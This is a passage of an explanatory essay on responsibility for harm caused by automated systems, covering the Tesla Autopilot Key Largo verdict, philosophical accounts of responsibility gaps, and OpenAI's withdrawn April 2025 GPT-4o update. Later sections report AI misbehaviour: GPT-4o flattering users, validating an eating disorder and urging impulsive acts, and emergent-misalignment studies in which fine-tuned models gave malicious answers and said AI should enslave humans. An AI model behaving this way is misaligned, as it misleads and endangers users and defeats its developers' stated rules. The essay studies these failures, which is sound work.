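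One obvious weakness of this evidence is that nothing shows McGee had seen the commercial or heard these remarks, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about one in fourteen, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but a worrying one for a system that depends on people watching it.

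The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It also considered the name misleading. Tesla objects that the regulator reached this view five years after the crash, in an investigation unrelated to McGee.

### The verdict in dollars

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed two claims to go to trial: that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and that it had failed to warn drivers of the risks. She held that McGee's own carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel 2025).

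Under Florida law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it is not reasonably safe because the maker left out a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, that it monitored their attention poorly, and that its emergency brake did not respond to obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that only one other model in 2019, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted its driver assistance to particular roads.

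Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) gives the percentages, and Tesla's motion gives the sums in the judgment. In millions of dollars, they work out as follows:

| Award | Jury's total | Tesla's 33% | Driver's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family, first award | 35.00 | 11.55 | 23.45 |
| Benavides Leon's family, second award | 24.00 | 7.92 | 16.08 |
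| Angulo | 70.00 | 23.10 | 46.90 |
| Total | 129.00 | 42.57 | 86.43 |

The jury added 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla therefore owes 242.57 million, almost twice what the jury thought the injuries were worth, although it bears only a third of the fault. McGee wasn't a defendant, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). So the judgment doesn't order him to pay anything, and his 67 per cent share of the fault only reduces what Tesla has to pay.

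The division of fault may also affect the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law limits them to three times the compensation it owes, which would be 127.71 million dollars, for a total of 170.28 million. According to Michigan Public (2025), the plaintiffs base the multiple on all the compensatory damages, not just Tesla's share. That would put the limit at 387 million, three times 129 million, so the 200 million in punitive damages would stand. If Tesla is right, each percentage point of fault that a jury moves from the driver to the company adds 1.29 million to the compensation Tesla owes and 3.87 million to the limit on punitive damages.

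In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The plaintiffs responded that the jury heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

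Other groups have joined the argument because the verdict may affect future products. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an interest in the answer, and a single verdict is not much evidence for either position.

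### Was there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines learn while they are in use, so their behaviour depends on their experience as well as on what programmers wrote.
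3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine has learned to do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms that our usual ideas of responsibility do not cover.

Robert Sparrow reaches a similar point by elimination in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do, because the programmers no longer control a machine that makes its own choices, and they may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but didn't pick the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it seems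 to blame the officer for its choice. That leaves the machine, but we can't punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to fight a war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Key Largo is a poor example of either argument. Engineers use software that learns for tasks like recognising a parked car in a camera image, and the car did recognise the Tahoe. On Tesla's account, it failed to brake because engineers had decided not to connect that recognition to the brakes, so they could predict this behaviour. They could also predict the driver's part in the crash. As proof of its care, Tesla told the court that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads. This also means the company can't say that such misuse surprised it.

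McGee's role hardly leaves a responsibility gap either. He knew that watching the road was his job, and he had ignored alarms for months. He and Tesla each had some knowledge and some control, so the jury's difficulty was having two candidates for blame, whereas Matthias and Sparrow worry about cases with none.

The two kinds of damages would work differently in a real gap, where nobody is to blame. A product-liability claim can succeed without proof that anybody at the company was reckless, as long as the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. A court could use a rule like this to make someone pay even when nobody was at fault, much as Luciano Floridi's idea of responsibility without fault would allow. For punitive damages, someone must deserve blame, because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. If the Eleventh Circuit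 strikes out the $200 million in punitive damages but keeps the compensation, the result will look more like a court allocating a loss than finding a culprit.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that when something terrible happens, people want to punish a wrongdoer. A robot isn't a suitable target, and its maker may have done nothing that deserves punishment, so people may find no proper target, or settle on the wrong person. Tesla raises a similar worry about the trial, without using Danaher's term, when it says that the plaintiffs' lawyers inflamed the jury with evidence about Musk, lost data and other accidents. Still, compensation leaves Danaher's gap open, because money paid without blame doesn't satisfy people who want a wrongdoer punished.

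Other philosophers deny that there is a general gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding people responsible covers several practices, including asking for an explanation and demanding repair, and that most of them still work when machines are involved. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci instead separate a gap in culpability from gaps in people's ability to explain what happened, in public accountability, and in people's awareness of their duties beforehand. The last gap fits Key Largo best, because McGee could state his duties accurately after the crash but in the car behaved as though the system had taken over some of them.

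A harder case for those who deny the gap would be a car that learned to steer entirely through training and swerved into a cyclist for no reason its engineers could find. They could not have predicted that swerve, so Matthias's third premise would be true, but they could have foreseen failures of that kind. Whether that makes them blameworthy depends on how often they expected such failures, what tests they ran, and how dangerous the human drivers replaced by the system were. Matthias's argument works only if his first premise requires knowledge of the particular event, and we don't normally require that. If someone falls into a hole that a builder left uncovered at night, we blame the builder even though he couldn't have known who would fall in.

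### Who was leading?

Sven Nyholm thinks Matthias and Sparrow are wrong to start by imagining a machine that acts on its own. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent. It pursues goals in one domain, responds to a representation of its surroundings, and follows rules such as speed limits. But people supervise it and can stop it or take over. Unlike a responsible agent, it also can't discuss its reasons or respond to criticism. Nyholm therefore describes driving with such a car as a collaboration in which humans are in charge.

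In one of his comparisons, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child may do most of the work, but the adult had the idea and directs the robbery, so we hold the adult responsible. Similarly, a car doing most of the driving doesn't show that no one is responsible.

To find out which human is in charge, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can start it, take over or stop it, and whose preferences it follows. He also asks who can better observe how it behaves on the road, and who understands in broad terms how it works.

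Most of the answers about the final minute at Key Largo point to McGee. He had started Autopilot, could have stopped it by braking, and had chosen the destination and the speed. The two sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. The answers are less clear for the previous three months. McGee saw each journey, but Tesla had a record of all his strikeouts, understood the system far better than he did, and could have changed the software to keep him locked out.

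Nyholm distinguishes cars that the owner supervises from cars that the manufacturer monitors and updates, and thinks that responsibility shifts towards the manufacturer in the second case. The 2019 Model S was both supervised by its owner and monitored and updated by Tesla. Nyholm's questions are still useful here if we ask them separately about the moment of the crash and the months before it, and don't insist that only one party was the leader.

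It is less clear that "collaboration" is the right word. Autosteer did not know that McGee had dropped his phone and shared no plan with him, so this wasn't joint action in the usual sense. Nyholm could say that the word still captures something about the driver's job. Unlike someone using a hammer, who has to hit the nail, a driver using Autosteer has to watch it and step in when necessary, and McGee failed to do this. But we could also say that he failed to supervise a tool, and his responsibility would be the same.

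### Grades of action

In *Where the Action Is* (2008), the German sociologist Werner Rammert argues that action in high-technology settings is distributed among people, machines and programs. He thinks researchers should ask how much of the action each contributes and at what level, rather than look for a leader. The lowest level is causality, which means making a difference, whether a brief disturbance or a lasting change. The next is contingency, the ability to act differently, which ranges from selecting among preset options to producing new ones. The highest is intentionality, which ranges from behaviour we find it useful to explain in terms of aims to people reflecting on their aims and discussing them with others.

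Rammert gives the example of an airliner full of holidaymakers. In his view, the whole constellation of people, organisations and programs flies the plane, though it's natural to say that the pilot does. The airline decided where the plane should go, and controllers on the ground direct the traffic. For much of the journey, the autopilot holds the course and altitude while other programs process the instrument readings. The pilot's part changes with the phase of the flight.

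This approach describes the last minute of McGee's drive better than "he was driving" or "the car was driving itself". He controlled the speed with his foot, while Autosteer corrected the direction as he kept a hand on the wheel. The car's cameras monitored the road better than he did, but nobody had connected that monitoring to the brakes. In Rammert's terms, Autosteer made a constant causal difference and had some contingency, since it selected steering movements within limits that Tesla had set. We could describe it as trying to stay in the lane, but it had no aims to reflect on.

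The description also shows that the arrangement was weak because nothing linked the tasks involved in stopping at a junction, although someone or something could do each of them. An engineer could use that result, but a jury could not get a verdict from it, because a high grade of activity does not imply blame. Autosteer was more active than McGee in keeping the car straight, and McGee was to blame partly because he was doing so little. Rammert's levels describe who does what, and he doesn't offer them as a method for assigning fault.

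### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that blame goes to whoever was closest to the controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can instead protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, by absorbing the blame for an accident they had little control over.

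One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at a height where they rarely did so, and they misjudged the situation and stalled the aircraft. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but the automation had made such mistakes more likely by giving pilots less practice and then handing over control when the airspeed readings had failed.

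McGee fits this description only in part. He could have avoided the crash by looking up, so Autopilot didn't leave him with an emergency he couldn't manage. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and drivers without it have also run that stop sign. Another of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had become complacent because he trusted the car to cover for him, but she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car.

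Elish's concept applies better to Tesla's argument that the crash was entirely the driver's doing. Marquette University Law School calls this a "blame the driver" strategy and takes the verdict as a warning that it may not work with juries. The same university's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Autopilot had been implicated in over a dozen American deaths before this trial without a significant finding of liability against the company. That record doesn't prove that drivers took the blame unfairly, since many may have deserved it. But Tesla has a clear incentive to blame them, because each point of the 67 per cent of fault assigned to McGee, who wasn't a party to the trial, saves it money.

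### How people blame a driver and a car

Experiments can test whether this is a general tendency. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Counterparts When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was a person and which was a machine. In some stories only one driver made a mistake, for example when the second driver swerved into someone the car would otherwise have missed. In others both were at fault, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

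When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that it could be unwise to let juries set safety standards for them.

The Key Largo crash resembles their second type of story, because neither McGee nor the car braked. The jury's split is in the same direction as their result. But nobody knows what the correct split was, so McGee's 67 per cent share doesn't show that the jurors were too easy on Tesla. And 200 million dollars in punitive damages doesn't look like a weak reaction.

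In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues examined whether people make allowances for a driver whom automation has put in a difficult position. Participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This is the closest experimental support for Elish's idea, because participants shifted the blame onto the driver even though they understood how much control the driver had.

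People may blame someone in a driverless car even if that person has no way to control it. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), Siming Zhai, Lin Wang and Peng Liu ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants. They compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, after the same injury to a pedestrian. None of the three could steer or brake, yet participants held the two people in driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi's passenger. Participants expected those two to have foreseen what using a driverless car might lead to, but didn't think they had more control.

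People can also be harsh towards machines. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. Participants blamed the automated cars more, including in situations that are harder for a machine. The results are compatible if the presence of a careless human matters. A machine that errs alone gets more blame than a person would, but when a person also errs, some of the blame can go to that person, who is an easier target.

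All these participants judged short written stories, but the jurors in Miami heard witnesses, saw data from the car and received instructions on the law. The experiments can therefore suggest a bias to look for, but can't show that these jurors had it.

### What the percentages measure

The jury's percentages divide fault for the crash and don't measure who did the driving. Autopilot was steering, but the jury gave it no share. The law treats Autopilot as Tesla's product, and a share for it would have been useless to the plaintiffs because software has no money. Tesla received 33 per cent for a defective design and inadequate warnings, although nobody at the company was doing anything to the car that night.

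Causal contributions don't add up to 100 per cent either. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern measure a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to nil, five votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At Key Largo, the crash would not have happened if McGee had braked in time, so *k* is 0 and his degree is 1. If the plaintiffs are right that a better emergency brake would have stopped the car, its absence also has a degree of 1, and the two degrees add up to 2. A court dividing damages has to make the shares total 100 per cent.

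The division of fault could also change while the driving stayed the same. Suppose McGee had never had a strikeout, and a Tesla salesman had assured him that the car would stop at every junction. McGee and Autosteer could still have done the same things on Card Sound Road, with the same result, but a reasonable jury would put much more of the fault on Tesla. The difference would lie in what each party had known and promised before the journey, which the car's record of steering and braking would not show.

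## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a model that broke its makers' written rule

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in one public document, the Model Spec, whereas Tesla made its promises about Autopilot in an owner's manual, a commercial and its chief executive's remarks. In the Model Spec edition of 11 April 2025, OpenAI told its models not to flatter people. Two weeks later it updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

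Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. The company wrote the rule, trained and tested the model, and ran the service. Although this gave it more control over its product than most designers have, the model still did what the rule forbade.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

The longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timetable. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

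Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting its evaluators' quirks instead of improving its answers. OpenAI reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

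The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believes that they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The shorter account adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a compliment on a business plan at first but later wish they had heard about its flaw.

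Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Staff who know the Model Spec well spent time talking to the model too. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the tone and style, and some thought the behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

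The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault. OpenAI judged the results by users' ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well on all three measures. The new training signal came from the same kind of rating, so the trial partly tested whether the training had worked.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. But they include the embarrassing fact that the company overruled its own testers, which makes the rest easier to believe.

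### What the rule said

The rule is in a section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) headed "Don't be sycophantic". It tells the assistant to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for a critique should get constructive criticism. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. A good answer praises the details but mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, while a bad answer only praises the details.

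The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from companies that build products on the model, then those from end users, and finally guidelines that the context of a conversation can override. The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so users may switch it off, but only explicitly, presumably with a request such as "just tell me it's brilliant."

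This ranking doesn't cover a thumbs-up, because the people who pressed the button weren't giving the model an instruction. Under the Spec, a user's instruction could at most have changed that user's own conversations, but the ratings changed how ChatGPT treated everyone through their effect on the reward.

OpenAI admits in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. The document sets out aims, so anyone who read it as a description of ChatGPT would have been misled even before the update.

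### From the rule to the reward

After writing a rule for a model, OpenAI's staff have to turn it into training, and the intention behind the rule can get lost at several points in that process.

The company first trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. But a set of examples always fits more than one rule. If every ideal answer to an amateur poet contains two compliments and one criticism, the model could learn to be frank, or to attach one small criticism to any amount of praise.

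Next come the rewards, for which OpenAI combines several signals. It wants these to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Agreement with the Spec is therefore one ingredient among several. If the signals are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and their weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, a simple way to combine them is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

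Two changes to a model can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose that, with the old signals, the frank answer to the poet scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one. If OpenAI adds a signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.2 after weighting, the frank answer still leads by 0.1. The same happens if OpenAI instead adds a different signal that favours flattery by the same amount. But if OpenAI adds both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to make flattery more common. These numbers are invented, since neither account gives the real weights, and some of the changes in April, such as the fresher data, were not reward signals.

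Finally, the model generalises from what earned it a reward. Ratings of answers about poems can affect answers about medicines, and no one decides how far this effect extends. Unlike the agents in the experiments on performance targets, the model didn't have to cheat to get its reward, because pleasing the user was one of the things OpenAI had asked for.

### A risk that OpenAI had already discussed

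OpenAI titled its longer account after something it had "missed", though the same account mentions that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet built that work into its pre-release checks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, the company had already said that it wanted a less sycophantic ChatGPT when it expanded the Model Spec to 63 pages, two months before the update.

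Outside researchers had also described the mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and that models trained to imitate people's ratings sometimes scored such answers higher too. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

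In OpenAI's defence, "known risk" is a loose phrase. Training a model on human ratings always carries some risk of flattery, but a company can know this without knowing that a particular mixture of changes will produce so much of it. Perhaps only running the new model could have shown that.

But OpenAI did run the new model before releasing it, and some of the people responsible for spotting problems noticed something. The company could easily have run a specific test, giving the model the haiku from its own Spec a hundred times and counting how often the answer mentioned the syllables. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a few weeks would also have done very little harm. Even if nobody could have predicted how the changes would combine, people failed to foresee the harm mainly because they didn't check for it, which is a poor excuse.

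One part of OpenAI's defence is stronger. The company says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not focused on this use. Flattery about stopping one's medication may do harm that flattery about a haiku does not, so the change in use made a fault that OpenAI already knew about more dangerous. Even so, a company that can see how people use its service is well placed to notice such a change.

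OpenAI withdrew the update quickly and promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

### Johnson's landmine

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives an account of how designers' intentions get into machines. She holds that a computer system is a moral entity, because what it does matters morally and people made it that way on purpose, but not a moral agent.

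Johnson starts from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's mental states, including an "intending to act", cause the agent to do something that affects somebody who can be helped or harmed. A computer's internal states also cause it to do things that affect people, so it meets every condition except having mental states. For Johnson, the intending to act matters most. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and both have a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot. She attributes this difference to human freedom, which a computer lacks.

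Some people reply that programmers don't fully determine what learning programs do either. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters for morality. That is a reason to doubt the resemblance, but her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents requires denying it.

She claims that computers have intentionality, which designers put into them, meaning that a system is poised to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, is poised to turn typed words into a list of results, even though no programmer specified every list. Using it involves the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user. In this version, the user is whoever uses the system, not the party that commissioned it.

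Johnson illustrates this with a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The designers and the soldiers didn't intend to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns better ways of getting in. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says this "makes no difference". The program learns as its designer programmed it to, and its designer and user are taking a risk whose consequences they can't foresee.

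GPT-4o fits this account less well than the worm does. The worm learned to get better at what its designer wanted, and the landmine exploded under pressure, as its designer intended. OpenAI wrote that it intended the model not to flatter people, but training left the model disposed to flatter them.

Johnson could answer that OpenAI also built a reward and intended the model to score well on it, which it did. On this view, the model carried the intention built into its training, not the one in the written rule. This saves her claim but weakens it, because the model reliably carries only the effects of its designers' choices, and someone has to test whether those effects match anything the designers intended.

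In Johnson's triad the designer creates the system and the user sets it going, but the users who rated ChatGPT's answers also helped to shape it. A person who pressed the thumbs-up after a kind answer only meant that they liked it, and had no intention about what ChatGPT should tell a stranger with an eating disorder. Their ratings affected the model without making them its designers. OpenAI decided to collect the ratings, turn them into a reward and give that reward a certain weight, so the designer's intentions in the triad are OpenAI's. The raters resemble the people whose writing ends up in the training data, because both supply material for a design they don't control.

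The designers' ignorance matters a good deal for blame, although it makes no difference to whether the machine is a moral agent, which is Johnson's main concern. She notes at the outset that we don't hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee. We can blame designers for knowingly taking a risk, but how much depends on what they knew about it and what they did to reduce it. That is why OpenAI's discussions before April and its missing test are relevant.

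### A bed burns as wood

Johnson's account does not explain why a thing made for one purpose should settle into another. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers an explanation that begins with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. A natural thing has a principle of change within itself. An acorn, for example, grows into an oak because of what it is. A wooden bed, as a bed, has no such principle. It can burn or rot because it is wood, but if it breaks, somebody has to mend it. Its purpose comes from the people who make and use it.

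Nothing inside an artefact, then, holds it to its maker's purpose. Fourie adds that a complex artefact usually has several purposes at once. Computer hardware serves as the material for a model, the model serves as the material for a product, and the product becomes part of people's lives. Different people impose different ends at each level, and these ends can conflict. With ChatGPT in April 2025, for example, the Spec called for honesty, the new signal rewarded answers that people liked in the moment, and the user may have wanted comfort or the truth.

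Fourie distinguishes two ways that behaviour nobody specified can arise. The first is what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity. Once people give a system an end, certain means become necessary for reaching it, whether or not anyone listed them, just as building a house requires bricks and beams. The second is accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Both had reasons to be there, but neither went to meet the other.

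Fourie applies the distinction to instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which would help an AI system reach many other goals. The distinction also separates two parts of OpenAI's explanation of the flattery. Flattery isn't strictly necessary for a good rating, since people also reward correct answers, but it is such an easy way to get one that designers who reward good ratings should expect it. The way several separately developed changes combined to weaken the primary signal looks more like the meeting at the market. Designers can anticipate the first sort of cause by asking what behavior their reward makes useful, but they have to test the finished combination to find the second.

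Fourie concludes that developers should manage such tendencies, because they are ordinary features of complex artefacts and can't be removed like software bugs. Fourie says explicitly that this doesn't mean accepting harmful behaviour, though a company might find the conclusion convenient after a bad release. OpenAI removed the worst of this flattery by restoring an older model, but it could not remove the general tendency to flatter, which remains as long as training relies partly on people's approval.

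### Six thousand pieces of bad code

A bed burns because it is made of wood, and we can ask what a language model does because of what it is made of. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on the same model, GPT-4o, though nothing in OpenAI's two accounts links the experiment to the update.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and to say that AI should enslave humans. On a selection of such questions, it gave answers of this kind about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. In its account of the study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not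 have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

That last comparison bears on Johnson's claim. The code was insecure in both cases, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed, so what the model learned depended on the intention the examples seemed to express. The researchers' real intention, to study a model, had no influence, and a saboteur with the same 6,000 examples would have got the same result.

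*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which a developer checking the data is more likely to overlook, had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for producing bad answers without showing it any. A reward is just a number and contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

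They looked for it by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the training. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into about two million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. The researchers took the thousand most promising features among those that had become more active and turned them up and down. Ten controlled the bad behaviour especially well. Turning up the strongest made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the retrained models behave better. This feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it a "toxic persona". On this explanation, the model had learned from human writing what villains are like, and training on the bad code made it more likely to act like one.

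Other researchers have tested or modified this idea:

- **An existing structure:** Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a set of directions in a model's internal activity before any bad training. Blocking them throughout the training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the lesson and not just its spread.
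- **Erosion:** *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as narrow training wearing away a model's safety training. Against this, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.
- **Collapse:** *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, besides moving it towards a darker one.

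The effect is less general than the most alarming examples suggest. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models trained on bad advice showed it clearly, in 18 per cent of answers. This was apparently because the training also included ordinary conversations. When Wang and colleagues used training data that people had written naturally, the model became broadly misaligned only if it also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. They could also reverse the effect of the insecure code with 200 harmless examples.

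The flattery of April 2025 was a familiar fault that OpenAI didn't measure. Emergent misalignment is a much better candidate for a kind of output that nobody could have predicted without running the system, since nobody would expect training on security flaws to lead a model to suggest a bank robbery. A company could have used that excuse in 2024, but one that trains a model on careless work today can read about the experiments first.

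### Giving the model reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published what it calls a constitution for Claude. It contains some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons, but it mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, and leaves Claude to judge how to apply that guidance.

One of Anthropic's reasons for this approach is that, as with the insecure code, training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader that nobody intended. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when somebody mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help, the model might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic hopes that a model given the reason as well as the rule will generalise in the right direction.

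OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic about the model's own judgement. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the assistant should consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity when it interprets instructions, but should never act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone explicitly tells it to. Anthropic wants Claude to be good in its own right, though it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight. The companies differ in degree, because OpenAI also explains many of the rules in its Spec.

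Anthropic goes furthest in hoping that Claude will agree with the document and regard the document's values as its own. It concedes that Claude's agreement would not be strong evidence that the document is right, since Anthropic trains Claude on it. An employee's acceptance of a company's code of conduct is some evidence in the code's favor, because the employee could have refused and the company did not produce the employee's opinions. Claude's agreement is closer to a test result showing that the training has worked.

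On Johnson's view, the constitution doesn't change what Claude is. Its reasons reach the model through the same examples and rewards as any rule, and can be lost at the same points. But they do change how Anthropic can explain any harm afterwards. OpenAI could point to a rule that GPT-4o had broken. If Claude uses its judgement and does harm, Anthropic has less of a rule to point to, because people at Anthropic chose to leave the decision to the model.

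### How well models keep to their documents

Researchers have begun to check models against these documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues took more than a hundred statements from developers' published rules, generated questions to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent across 16 models from six developers. A developer's own model may well be a lenient judge, so failing even this test is a bad sign.

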